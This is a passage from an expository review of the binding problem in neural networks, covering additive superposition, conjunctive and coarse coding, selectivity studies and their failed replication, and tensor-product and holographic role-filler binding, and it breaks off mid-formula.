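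Sparse recovery does not restore a lost pairing, even in a scene with only two objects. If the items are whole objects, recovering any two of them requires every set of four patterns to be linearly independent. In an additive code, the patterns for red square, blue circle, red circle and blue square are never linearly independent. If the items are features, the method correctly recovers red, blue, square and circle, but not which color belongs to which shape.

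### Measuring binding information

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define information about features separately from information about objects. Their feature code, F, is a list with a 1 for every feature present somewhere in a scene and a 0 for every absent feature. Their object code, O, is a similar list for all possible objects, each defined as a particular set of features. The representation, Z, is the network's activity in response to the scene.

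Binding information is the mutual information between the object code and the representation, written I(O;Z). It is the uncertainty about which objects are present, minus the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known:

I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z),

where H, the entropy, is the uncertainty in bits. For the two scenes with swapped colours, each equally likely, H(O) is 1 bit. Their sums are identical, so knowing Z removes none of it and I(O;Z) = 0.

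A slightly larger example shows why Huang and colleagues need a further measure. Let every scene contain one square and one circle, each red or blue with equal probability. In the table, the entries of O stand for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, in that order, and those of F and Z stand for red, blue, square and circle.

| Scene | Object code O | Feature code F | Sum Z |
|---|---|---|---|
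| Red square, red circle | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1, 1) |
| Blue square, blue circle | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 1, 1) |
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Blue square, red circle | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

With four equally likely scenes, H(O) is 2 bits. The sum identifies the scene completely half the time and otherwise leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so on average 0.5 bits remain and I(O;Z) is 1.5 bits. By this measure, a code that loses every pairing still has three quarters of the binding information, because if nothing in the scene is blue, both objects must be red.

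Huang and colleagues therefore also define binding information beyond features, I(O;Z|F), which is what the representation reveals about the objects to someone who already knows the feature code. Because the objects in a scene determine its features, they can prove that

I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z).

In the example, the sum gives all 1.5 bits of feature information, so the difference is zero. It could have been at most 0.5 bits, since knowing the features leaves the pairing open in only half the scenes.

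Even this measure reflects counts as well as pairings, because F records only whether a feature is present, not how many objects have it. If a triangle, also red or blue, is added to the square and the circle, there are six possible colourings in which both colours are present, three with one red object and three with two. The sum shows how many objects are red, which gives 1 bit beyond the feature code, out of a possible 2.6. Huang and colleagues also use a normalized version, divided by the total possible. On that scale this code would score 39 per cent, although it gives no information about which objects are red. A stricter measure would assume that the number of objects with each feature is already known.

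The definitions also depend on a list of features and objects fixed in advance. "Human" can be an object made of features such as "mammal" and "bipedal", or a feature in its own right, and this choice changes the amount of binding information. Still, the definitions make the earlier point about later layers exact. Huang and colleagues prove that if each layer of a network computes its activity only from the layer before, without added randomness, binding information beyond features cannot increase from one layer to the next. They also use the definitions to estimate how much binding information vision models hold.

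### Whether more units would help

One objection to the superposition catastrophe is that it comes from toy examples with four units, while brains and modern networks have many more. For crosstalk, the objection is largely right. *Parallel Activation of Distributed Concepts* (Gaskell, 1996) tests it on a problem from speech perception. When someone has heard only the beginning of "captain", the word could still be "captive", and some network models represent this by averaging the patterns for all the words that fit. Gaskell asked how many words such a blend can hold.

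The test used random patterns in which each unit had an even chance of being on or off. A blend counted as usable if its own words were closer to it, on average, than the nearest of 3,000 other words. With 200 units and two words, the blend was at an average distance of 0.36 from its own words and 0.53 from the nearest competitor. The gap shrank as more words were added. The number of words at which it vanished rose from about 4 with 50 units to about 32 with 800, so sixteen times as many units allowed only about eight times as many words. These limits apply to a decoder that compares the blend with each word separately. One that compared it with whole sets of words might do better.

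Gaskell also found that sparser patterns reduced capacity. With 200 units, it fell from about eight words to two as the share of active units dropped from 50 to 5 per cent. This seems to contradict the analysis that Feldman took from Willshaw, in which sparse patterns make a memory reliable. The distance measure probably explains the difference. The average of several sparse patterns is close to zero on most units, so any word with very few active units is close to it, even if they share no active units. A readout that counted how many of a word's units were active in the blend would not have this problem.

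When every word had exactly two active units, the capacity was also about two. The limit may come from ghosts, which are words that match a blend without being part of it. If one word uses units 1 and 2 and another uses units 3 and 4, a word that uses units 1 and 3 is exactly as close to their blend as they are.

Networks can also learn to cope with crosstalk. Bowers and colleagues trained networks with 200 hidden units to repeat lists of three-sound words presented one at a time, using 30 words for one network and 300 for another. They stopped training when each network could repeat six familiar words about half the time, roughly as well as people can. Only the network trained on 300 words did well on new words. Bowers and colleagues found that it had learned units that each stood for one thing, and they conclude that such selective codes help a network hold several items and generalize.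 They also report that an earlier network, by Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut, recalled lists of familiar letters with a distributed code, so crosstalk does not always force a network to give up distributed codes.

Their task contains a pairing problem too. The lists "ban, cep" and "ben, cap" use the same six sounds, so a network that only added up the sounds could not tell them apart. Their network could, because the words arrived separately. It could adjust its response to each sound according to the other sounds in the word before the words had to share the same units.

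Adding units does not recover lost pairings if the code remains a sum of features. The patterns for the 36 coloured shapes span at most eleven dimensions, however many units the layer has. Extra units help only if they make the code less additive, so that the pattern for each combination includes something beyond the sum of its features.

Even a small departure from additivity can preserve information about pairings. Trager and colleagues found that CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, represents phrases combining several concepts with vectors that are often close, but not exactly equal, to sums of one vector per concept. If a layer added such vectors together, whatever the approximation leaves out could keep swapped scenes slightly apart. Suppose a fifth unit responds only to red squares, at a level of 0.1. The red square and blue circle then give (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.1), and the red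 circle and blue square give (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). Random variation of about 0.1 in that unit would hide the difference most of the time, but averaging a hundred such units with independent noise would reduce the variation tenfold and make the difference easy to detect.

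## Conjunctive coding: units that respond to combinations

Conjunctive coding uses units, or whole patterns, that respond to a combination of features and not to each feature alone. A conjunctive unit might respond only to red squares, for example. This is the most direct way to keep a compound's pattern from being the sum of its features' patterns. Hinton and colleagues suggested it in the chapter where they described the binding problem using two dots.

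Their remedy assigns one unit to each combination of a horizontal and a vertical value, so the units cover the plane with small, non-overlapping zones. Dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) turn on two units, and dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) turn on two different ones, so the two scenes no longer produce the same activity.

### What a unit for every combination costs

If each property has ten values, coding two properties separately takes 20 units, while using one unit for every combination takes 100. With four properties, the numbers are 40 and 10,000. Hinton and colleagues state the general rule that, with k properties, the accuracy of a code with one unit per combination grows only as the kth root of the number of units. Doubling the number of values per property from ten to twenty, with four properties, increases the separate code from 40 units to 80 and the conjunctive code from 10,000 to 160,000.

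Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, consider an extreme case in which every object has 32 properties with 16 possible values each. Giving each possible object its own unit would take 16³² units, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Nearly all of these units would be inactive nearly all the time. Hinton and colleagues point out that an on/off unit conveys the most information, one bit, when it is on half the time. By their formula, a unit that is on one time in 10,000 conveys about 0.0015 bits. The 10,000 units for four properties can pick out one item among 10,000, but 14 on/off units could do the same if each item had its own pattern of activity. Using one unit per combination is sensible only when enough combinations are present at once to activate a large share of the units.

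Conjunctive codes also handle new combinations poorly. As with any local code, what a network learns about purple triangles does not carry over to purple circles, and each new combination needs a spare unit. Supporters of temporal synchrony, the remedy von der Malsburg proposed, have criticized both the number of units required and the failure to generalize. O'Reilly and Busby try to answer both criticisms in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*.

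Even a network with plenty of units must compute conjunctions before it pools features across places or moments. Suppose a red-square unit takes input from pooled colour and shape units and fires when red and square are both active. It will then fire for a scene with a red circle and a blue square, although the scene contains no red square. The unit must instead receive the features of one place or one moment. The units for zones of the plane meet this condition because each dot acts on them directly. A visual system that binds colour to shape in this way has to repeat its conjunctive units at every place, which is part of the reason Feldman's estimate reached a trillion.

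### Deciding whether "wig" is a word

A conjunctive code uses the most units when it gives each whole item its own unit. Hinton and colleagues use a tiny language to show that a network often needs far fewer. The first letter of each string is w or l, the second is i or e, and the third is either g or a letter that never completes a word. The only words are "wig" and "leg", so a decision unit should fire for those two strings but not for others such as "weg" and "lig".

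If the decision unit gets its input from units for single letters in particular positions, no choice of weights will work. Each of w, l, i and e occurs in one of the words and one of the nonwords. The two words together therefore contain exactly the same letters as the two nonwords, so no weights can favour both words over both nonwords. The unit meant to respond to red squares and green circles fails for the same reason.

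We can add a unit for "wi" and a unit for "le". Each has a weight of 1 from each of its two letters and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both letters are present. The decision unit can then have a weight of 1 from "wi", "le" and g, with the same threshold. "Wig" and "leg" each give it an input of 2, so it fires. "Weg" and "lig" give it only 1, from the g, and "wi" with the wrong ending also gives it 1, so it does not fire.

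Each word is still represented by a pattern over several pair units, and other words can share those units, so the code for words is not local. In a larger vocabulary, for example, the "wi" unit would also be active for "win" and "wit". Hinton and colleagues add that some problems need no conjunctions and others need conjunctions of three or more units. Because it is hard to know in advance what a problem needs, they would rather have a learning procedure find the conjunctions.

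### How large the combinations have to be

Pair units also help when two words are present together. Units for single letters cannot tell "ban, cep" from "ben, cap", but units for pairs of neighbouring letters can, because "ban" and "cep" activate "ba", "an", "ce" and "ep", while "ben" and "cap" activate "be", "en", "ca" and "ap".

But "ban" and "cap" activate "ba", "an", "ca" and "ap", and so do "bap" and "can". The same ambiguity now arises with letter pairs, because each word is coded as two pairs that share the middle letter and the code does not show which pairs belong together. Units that combine the first letter with the last would distinguish these lists, since "b" with "n" occurs only in the first.

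Units for every possible pair of properties are still not enough when there are more objects, such as four that vary in size, colour and shape.

| Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|
| Large red square | Small red square |
| Large blue circle | Small blue circle |
| Small red circle | Large red circle |
| Small blue square | Large blue square |

Each scene contains every combination of size and colour, of colour and shape, and of size and shape exactly once. A layer with a unit for each of these twelve pairs would be in the same state for both scenes, although they have no object in common. Only a unit sensitive to all three properties at once can distinguish them. In practice such coincidences become rarer as units code larger combinations, and a system that usually processes two or three objects at a time may do well with pairs.

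In 2000, Mel and Fiser analysed low-order conjunctive codes for text. O'Reilly and Busby say the work demonstrated that such a code, with the features spread over many units, can distinguish inputs that would look the same if coded by separate features. They add that Mel and Fiser did not show that a neural network would learn the code, or that the code would generalize systematically to new inputs.

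### Broad zones instead of narrow ones

Conjunctive coding needs many units largely because it gives each unit a single combination. Hinton and colleagues found that what they call coarse coding can cover a space of positions with far fewer units. Each unit has a large circular zone, the zones are placed at random and overlap, and a dot switches on every unit whose zone contains it. These units are still conjunctive, since both of the dot's coordinates have to be in range. One active unit narrows the dot's position only slightly, but all the active units together locate it more precisely, because the dot must lie where their zones overlap.

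To measure accuracy, Hinton and colleagues move a dot along a straight line and count how often the pattern of active units changes. It changes whenever the line crosses the edge of a zone, and the line crosses every zone whose centre lies within one radius of it. With n zones of radius r in a plane, the number of such zones is proportional to nr. In a space of k dimensions, the centres lie in a tube around the line whose cross-section grows as r to the power k − 1, so that

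accuracy ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹.

In a six-dimensional space, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32, without any extra units. Accuracy also grows in direct proportion to n, rather than to the kth root of n.

The zones must be small compared with the distances between objects to keep pairings apart. Suppose one scene has dots at (2, 8) and (7, 3), and another has them at (2, 3) and (7, 8). A zone of radius 2 centred on (3, 7) contains a dot in the first scene and none in the second. A zone of radius 6 with the same centre contains both dots in each scene, so its unit responds the same way to both. Hinton and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a zone's diameter should be about equal to the spacing between features present at the same time. Feldman's ghosts arise when objects are closer together than a zone's diameter.

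Coarse coding is also limited because nearby dots activate similar sets of units and therefore tend to have similar effects on the rest of the network. It works well if the right response to a dot is about the average of the right responses to its neighbours. This is nearly always true of position at a fine enough scale, but less obviously true of combinations such as colour and shape.

### One unit for several combinations

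O'Reilly and Busby extend the idea to colours and shapes. In their view, the objection that conjunctive coding needs too many units assumes a separate unit for each conjunction, which is the local kind of code that connectionists had given up elsewhere. Their smallest example has three colours, three shapes and six units, one for each feature. They add a seventh unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle.

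| Scene | Seventh unit |
|---|---|
| Red square, green circle | 0 |
| Red circle, green square | 1 |
| Red square, blue triangle | 1 |
| Red triangle, blue square | 0 |
| Green circle, blue triangle | 1 |
| Green triangle, blue circle | 0 |

There are nine sets of two colours and two shapes, and each can be paired in two ways. In all nine, the seventh unit is on for one pairing and off for the other. This is because its three combinations use each colour once and each shape once. Any two colours and two shapes therefore include at least one of the combinations, and if they include two, both belong to the same pairing.

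The trick does not scale up as it stands. With four colours and four shapes, no on/off unit of this kind can separate every swap. If it responded to two shapes of the same colour, some swap would leave it on both times. If it responded to only one shape per colour and one colour per shape, some set of two colours and two shapes would contain none of its combinations, so a swap within that set would leave it off both times. A unit with graded activity can separate every swap between two objects if the colours and shapes are numbered and the unit responds to each object with its colour number times its shape number. A swap then always changes the unit's total, by the difference between the colour numbers times the difference between the shape numbers. With three objects, however, different pairings can have equal totals. O'Reilly and Busby expect a realistic system to have many partly redundant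 units, none of which needs to be so carefully chosen. Role-filler binding produces such units systematically by multiplying whole patterns for colour and shape.

Cer and O'Reilly estimate how far this economy could go. If N objects each have D properties with F possible values, the number of possible arrangements is (Fᴰ)ᴺ. On/off units can distinguish that many states only if there are at least

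log₂ (Fᴰ)ᴺ = N D log₂ F

of them. With four objects, 32 properties and 16 values, this is 4 × 32 × 4 = 512 units. One unit per combination, repeated for each of the four objects, would take about 1.4 × 10³⁹. By coincidence, a code with one unit for each feature also takes 512 units, because 32 × 16 = 512. That code loses up to 142 bits about four objects, since each of the 31 properties after the first can be paired with it in 24 ways.

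The calculation answers the objection that conjunctive codes need impossibly many units. But it gives only a lower bound on the number of units, and Cer and O'Reilly acknowledge that it leaves open whether one fixed set of weights could produce such a code. A code close to the bound would have to assign almost every possible pattern of activity to some arrangement. Similar objects might then have dissimilar patterns, and a weighted sum might not be able to read out a single feature. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a network with so few units could learn the code or generalize from it.

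### What trained networks did with new combinations

O'Reilly and Busby therefore trained a network whose input is a four-by-four grid of locations with eight feature units at each. An object is any two of the eight features, which gives 28 possible objects, and every input contains two different objects in the same row or column. The network answers one of four questions about them. Two of the questions ask for the object at a given location or the location of a given object. The other two add the relation between the objects, such as whether the one in question is to the left of the other.

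All information from input to output passes through 200 hidden units, which learned a partly conjunctive code. After training, many of these units responded to low-order combinations of object, location and relation. Others responded to a location regardless of the object there, or to object features regardless of location.

To test generalization, O'Reilly and Busby left out two of the 28 objects and trained the network on part of the 62,400 possible inputs made from the rest. After training on about a quarter of these inputs, it was roughly 95 per cent correct on familiar objects in object-location combinations that no training question had covered. After training on about a tenth, it was roughly 80 per cent correct. On the two new objects, its error levelled off at about 15 per cent, however much training it had.

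The best results came from a learning procedure called Leabra, which corrects errors, makes units compete, and strengthens connections between units that are active together. A procedure that only corrected errors generalized about half as well, and a third procedure could not learn the task.

This is good evidence that a network can learn conjunctions and still handle new combinations. It is weaker evidence about how few units are needed, because sixteen on/off units would be enough to give each of the 62,400 inputs its own pattern. The two new objects also combined features that the network had been trained on separately in other objects. And the two objects in an input started out on separate units, since each location had its own eight, so the network had to keep them separate and pick out the part relevant to a question.

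Cer and O'Reilly tested a network on a task closer to using variables in a computer program. The network received a value in each of three slots and an instruction to put the values into the output slots in one of the six possible orders. Each slot could hold any of six values, so there were 6³ × 6 = 1,296 possible problems. The network, which had 300 hidden units, trained on 432 of the problems and then made two errors on 138 new ones.

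These were new sets of three values, though. If the training problems were a random third of the total, each value appeared in each slot under each instruction about twelve times. The network might have learned a separate rule for each slot under each instruction and applied the three relevant rules side by side. It had to generalize to new combinations of familiar parts, which is the systematicity that the critics asked for, but not to a value that had never appeared in a given slot.

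Cer and O'Reilly assign this kind of code to the back part of the cortex because a network needs much experience to form it. They assign other kinds of binding to the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. The hippocampus quickly stores a new episode as a conjunction of many features, using few active units so that memories overlap little, but it generalizes poorly. The prefrontal cortex keeps temporary bindings active while a task needs them. O'Reilly and Busby also think that conjunctions alone won't solve the binding problem, and that attention has to select one coherent object among several.

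### Networks that hold several words at once

O'Reilly and Busby's network learned partly conjunctive units because its questions required them. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, a study from the University of Bristol, makes the stronger claim that holding several things at once pushes a network towards highly selective units. The university's announcement illustrated this with people's names. If one unit stands for Monica and another for Joey, there is no ambiguity when both are active. The study suggests that the need to keep several words, objects or faces active together in short-term memory may explain why some cells in the cortex respond to so few things.

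*Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) describes the experiment in detail. The network reads a list of three-letter words, one at a time, and then has to switch on the output units for all of them, in any order. It is recurrent, meaning its 200 hidden units receive their own previous activity along with each new word, so everything it remembers has to share those units. One set of simulations used a vocabulary of 30 words and the other used 300, drawn from the 1,000 that can be made from ten first consonants, ten vowels and ten final consonants. Separate networks trained on lists of one, three, five or seven words.

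The one-word lists are the control. A network that has to remember only one word never adds one word's pattern to another's, so no ambiguity can arise. Any selective units that appear only with longer lists would be due to holding several words at once.

A unit counted as selective for a word if its activity for that word differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, from its activity for every other word. The test for a letter compared all words containing it with all words without it. With a vocabulary of 30 words, the number of selective units increased as lists got longer and as the input patterns for different words overlapped more. In the hardest condition, where lists had seven words and each letter was a pattern over three input units, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a unit selective for them.

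With 300 words there were more words than hidden units, and no unit was selective for a word. Some units were selective for a letter instead. Networks trained on single words had no such units, those trained on lists of three had an average of six, and those trained on lists of five or seven had an average of 28. Accuracy fell as the lists got longer, from 100 per cent for single words to 95, 80 and about 20 per cent for lists of three, five and seven.

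This is mainly a test of crosstalk. The network received words one at a time, with each word's letters already grouped, and had to report which words it had seen. With 30 words, having a unit for each word removes the crosstalk and also keeps each word's letters together.

The letter units, by contrast, are selective but not conjunctive, because a unit that responds to every word containing n responds to one feature in all its combinations. If the hidden layer represented a list only as a set of active letters, it would lose the information about which letters occurred together. In a list of seven words that share no letters, the seven first consonants, seven vowels and seven final consonants can form 343 combinations. About 100 of these would be words in a vocabulary of 300, and the letter units would not identify the seven that had been in the list. Networks that recalled long lists correctly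 must therefore have used other units, or finer differences in activity, to represent combinations of letters.

### A replication that failed

Martin ran the same task in newer software with the harder input code and found no such effect. A first set of 40 networks with 200 hidden units recalled lists about as well as the original networks, and got all seven words right in 29 per cent of the hardest lists. The highest selectivity of any unit was 0.26 for a word and 0.17 for a letter, well below the threshold of 0.5. Even by a looser criterion, the number of selective units did not grow with list length.

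Martin then started the networks with weights spread between −1 and 1, as the Bristol group had. The selectivity of the most selective unit rose to 0.47. But with the small vocabulary, about as many units passed the looser test for words in the control networks, which were trained on single words so that nothing could be ambiguous, as in networks trained on lists of seven, where ambiguity was greatest. The averages were 39.0 and 39.4 units.

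Long short-term memory units, which have gates that control what they store and forget, did better still. They recalled all seven words from the vocabulary of 300 in 98 per cent of lists, and no unit's selectivity for a word exceeded 0.097. Letters alone would have left the lists ambiguous, so the network must have used a conjunctive code, spread over its units, in which each word's pattern contained more than the sum of its letters' patterns.

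Untrained networks gave the clearest sign that some of the selectivity comes from the starting weights. With the wide range of starting weights, one untrained unit had a selectivity of 0.498 for a word. In general, untrained networks resembled trained networks with the same starting weights more closely than trained networks with different starting weights resembled each other. Martin suggests that chance explains much of the selectivity, because the gap between the most active word and the next is likely to be larger among 30 words than among 300.

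The replication was not exact. Networks would not learn in Martin's software with the original learning procedure and hidden units that started each list at 0.5, so Martin used other settings. Chance cannot explain why the original networks had more letter units with the larger vocabulary, and Martin has no explanation for that result. The Bristol finding may depend on its particular training procedure, but the replication does rule out the stronger conclusion that a network must become highly selective to hold several words at once.

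### The argument over new items

The Bristol group's interest in combinations goes back to a dispute over serial order. Most models of short-term memory use the same unit for an item wherever it appears in a list, and bind it temporarily to a position. Botvinick and Plaut's network instead learned codes for an item in a particular position. Bowers, Damian and Davis (2009), in *A Fundamental Limitation of the Conjunctive Codes Learned in PDP Models*, criticized the network for using such codes. A network trained to recall lists of letters, with each letter coded as a pattern over five units, usually failed when tested with a single letter it had not been trained on.

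Botvinick and Plaut replied with a network that was trained on 999 of 1,000 possible syllables and could recall the thousandth. The Bristol group then found that training on 500 of 600 syllables was also enough for a network to recall new ones. This suggested that the variety of the training items mattered more than the conjunctive code. In the group's later simulations with 30 and 300 words, only the network with the larger vocabulary could recall new words, which supports that interpretation.

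Bowers and colleagues found selective units in the network that generalized and predicted the same pattern in the earlier networks. They report that, as predicted, the earlier networks that succeeded on new items had learned selective codes, while those that failed used distributed ones.

The details weaken this case for selectivity. According to Martin, the network with the small vocabulary recalled familiar lists without any selective units, so it did not need them to overcome crosstalk. The network with the large vocabulary had 33 units selective for letters. Removing one of them lowered accuracy on words containing its letter by 25 per cent on average. If that unit alone had coded the letter, the network should have been unable to recall those words, so other units also represented the letter.

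Selective letter units may still help with new words, because a new word is a new combination of familiar letters. Bowers and colleagues use this argument to explain generalization, but it favors separate features over conjunctive coding, in which units respond to combinations so that the network does not confuse them. A network that both generalizes and keeps track of which features belong together probably needs both kinds of unit, as O'Reilly and Busby's network had.

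### Concepts learned separately

In all of these recall experiments, the network trained on lists, so it learned each word alongside others. Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani set a stricter requirement in *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition*. They define cognitive superposition as reactivating and holding in mind several concepts that the system learned separately. People do this easily, and can imagine an apple on a piano without ever having seen one.

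Consider a red-square detector with weights (1, 0, 1, 0) over units for red, green, square and circle. It fires when its weighted input exceeds 1.5, which gives the correct response to every object shown alone. When a red circle and a green square appear together, their patterns sum to (1, 1, 1, 1). The detector's weighted input is then 2, so it fires even though no red square is present. Training on single objects does not penalize this error, which occurs only when objects appear together.

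Networks that learn by correcting errors also tend to spread each item over the same units, so the patterns they learn usually overlap. Hebb proposed an older alternative, in which cells that are active together strengthen their connections and cells that are active at different times weaken theirs. Each concept can then acquire a largely separate group of cells, and two such groups can be active together without much confusion. This moves back towards having one block of units for each concept, so the network generalizes somewhat less well.

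"Cannot" is too strong if it refers to any network with overlapping patterns, since weights can still recover linearly independent patterns from a sum. Separate training does not guarantee that the network will learn such weights, or patterns that allow them.

Almost every list used to test Martin's networks was new to them, because there are about 4 × 10¹³ sets of seven words in a vocabulary of 300 and each network was trained on at most tens of millions of lists. But the vocabulary has only 44,850 pairs of words, and each pair had appeared many times in training. A test of Vanegdom and colleagues' claim would have to keep some pairs of words apart throughout training and then present them together.

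## Role-filler binding: multiplying patterns before adding them

With conjunctive coding, a designer has to choose which combinations get units or train a network to find them. Role-filler binding uses a rule instead. The network multiplies the pattern for each role, such as the one who loves, by the pattern for its filler, such as John, and then adds the products. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed the general theory in the late 1980s in response to an attack on connectionism that used sentences as its examples.

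### "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"

Suppose a network has one node each for John, loving and Mary. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" then activate the same three nodes. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a solution Hinton had proposed a year earlier: descriptors that each stand for an identity in a role. "John as agent" and "John as patient" become different features, so the two sentences activate different sets of features.

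Role-specific features, such as John-agent, fail when a sentence has two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. So does "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". The features don't record which agent goes with which patient, just as separate features for color and shape don't record which color goes with which shape. The network could have finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that it would then need about as many features as the language has sentences. They cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

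Fodor and Pylyshyn's other objection is that if John-agent is a basic feature with no parts, it is no more closely related to John-patient than to "has a handle". A network could therefore represent "John loves the girl" without being able to represent "the girl loves John". But anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other, a property Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity. They explain it by saying that thoughts, like sentences, are made of parts, and that these two thoughts have the same parts.

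They accept that a network could have structured representations if it implemented a conventional symbol-processing computer. But connectionism would then be a theory of the mind's hardware, and the symbol processing would explain the psychology. Connectionists therefore had to show how a network could represent structure without simply implementing a symbol processor.

### Multiplying, then adding

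*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes a way to bind a filler to a role by multiplying their activity patterns. It uses one set of units for fillers, another for roles, and one binding unit for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit. Each binding unit's activity is the product of the activities of its filler unit and its role unit. Together, these products form the outer product, or tensor product, of the two patterns, written filler ⊗ role.

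For the coloured shapes, colour is the filler and shape is the role. Red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), square is (1, 0) and circle is (0, 1). Each object's grid has one row per colour unit and one column per shape unit. If a scene contains two objects, the network adds their grids.

| Scene | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red square alone | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue circle alone | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
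| Red square and blue circle | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Red circle and blue square | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The red square and blue circle give the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal. Swapping the colours moves the 1s off the diagonal, so the two scenes now have different representations.

The result does not depend on these simple patterns. For any patterns at all, the difference between the two scenes is

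(red ⊗ square + blue ⊗ circle) − (red ⊗ circle + blue ⊗ square) = (red − blue) ⊗ (square − circle).

The difference is zero only if red and blue have the same pattern or square and circle do. With more objects, every pairing of colours with shapes gives a different sum as long as the colour patterns are linearly independent and so are the shape patterns. The products of six colours and six shapes then span 36 dimensions, compared with eleven when the patterns are only added.

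In the table, each binding unit is a conjunctive unit for one combination, because only one unit is active in each pattern. Smolensky shows that several older schemes are special cases of the method. If each role has its own unit but the fillers are distributed, the grid divides into a separate module for each role, like the agent and patient modules that Hinton and colleagues proposed. If both are distributed, each binding unit responds to a feature of the filler together with a feature of the role, and every binding can spread over the whole grid.

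### Getting the filler back

Unbinding recovers the filler of a given role. To find the colour of the square, the network takes a weighted sum of each row, with the square's pattern as the weights. For the red square and blue circle, this gives (1, 0), which is red. For the swapped scene, it gives (0, 1), which is blue.

With distributed patterns, the result is

red × (square · square) + blue × (circle · square).

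If every pattern has length 1 and the two shapes are orthogonal, the first dot product is 1 and the second is 0, so only red remains. If the shapes overlap with a dot product of 0.3, the result is red plus 0.3 of blue, or (1, 0.3) with the colour patterns above. Smolensky calls this error an intrusion. For roles of equal length, the size of the intrusion equals the cosine of the angle between them.

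The network can remove the intrusion by reading with a slightly different pattern, one that has a dot product of 1 with the square and 0 with the circle. Here that pattern is

(square − 0.3 × circle) / 0.91.

Such a pattern exists for every role if the role patterns are linearly independent. As with the readouts for "cat" and "happy", the correction increases sensitivity to noise. The corrected pattern amplifies random noise by only 5 per cent at an overlap of 0.3, but more than threefold at an overlap of 0.95.

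The method needs units that multiply, but a standard unit only adds weighted signals. Smolensky uses three-way junctions, an idea from Hinton, which multiply the signals on any two of their lines and send the product along the third. The same junctions can therefore bind and unbind, and a simple error-correcting rule can learn the corrected patterns used for unbinding.

Smolensky also distinguishes the number of bindings a network can make at once from the number it can hold. A network with one set of filler and role units makes one binding at a time, but its binding units can accumulate many. Smolensky compares this with vision, which appears to bind properties to locations in only a small region during any 50 milliseconds, yet maintains a representation of a rich scene.

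### Choosing what to bind

Multiplication alone does not solve Fodor and Pylyshyn's two-clause problem. If the roles are just agent and patient, the products for the people add up to

(John + Bill) ⊗ agent + (Mary + Sally) ⊗ patient,

which mixes the two clauses just as separate agent and patient modules do. Smolensky's own example is letters bound to their positions, where the strings "ab" and "cd" together have the same sum as "ad" and "cb".

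One remedy is to make the role more specific. With roles such as "agent of loving" and "patient of hating", Fodor and Pylyshyn's two sentences have different sums. Smolensky credits Hinton with suggesting units that each respond to a feature of an object, a feature of a relation and a role, which is equivalent. But "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" still has the same sum as "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary", because both clauses use the same two roles.

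A three-way product solves this case as well:

John ⊗ loves ⊗ Mary + Bill ⊗ loves ⊗ Sally.

Multiplying the patterns for agent, verb and patient together ties each agent to its own patient. If each word's pattern covers 20 units, the product takes 20³ = 8,000 binding units, however many sentences the language has. This answers the objection that finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would be too numerous. The network computes that feature's pattern from the patterns for loving and Mary, so no unit has to be set aside for it.

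The choice of roles determines what the code can distinguish. Smolensky's example is Rumelhart and McClelland's model of English past tenses, which bound each sound to its two neighbours. The vowel of "weed" was bound to the role of having a w before it and a d after it. This suits past tenses, whose endings depend on neighbouring sounds, but it cannot distinguish a string of three a's from a string of four.

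### Nesting and the size of the grid

Fodor and Pylyshyn add a harder case in a footnote. A network should distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". Both contain the same two clauses, so each clause must itself fill a role, either cause or effect. The binding for the first clause becomes

John ⊗ loves ⊗ Mary ⊗ cause.

With 20 units for each pattern, this takes 160,000 binding units, and nesting the sentence inside "Ann thinks that ..." would take 3.2 million. Each further level multiplies the total by the number of units in another role pattern. Clauses at different depths also have grids of different sizes, so the network cannot simply add them or pass them to the same set of weights.

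### Products that stay the same length

In the early 1990s Tony Plate, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, proposed holographic reduced representations, which keep every product as long as the patterns that went into it. Plate's method is circular convolution, written ⊛, which adds the entries of the outer product in groups. For patterns a and b over three units, the result c is

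c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃ + a₃b₂
c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₃b₃
c₃ = a₁b₃ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₁.

All nine products are still there, but they are squeezed into three numbers. The patterns used earlier to show that addition loses pairings were red (2, 1, 0), blue (0, 1, 2), square (1, 0, 1) and circle (1, 1, 0). Adding them gave (4, 3, 3) for both scenes. Circular convolution gives these results instead:

| Scene | First object | Second object | Sum |
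|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 3) | (5, 2, 5) |
| Red circle, blue square | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 2) | (3, 6, 3) |

Three units are enough to tell these two scenes apart. Because the product has the same length as its parts, it can also be a filler in its turn. The pattern for a whole clause can be

verb ⊛ loves + agent ⊛ John + patient ⊛ Mary,

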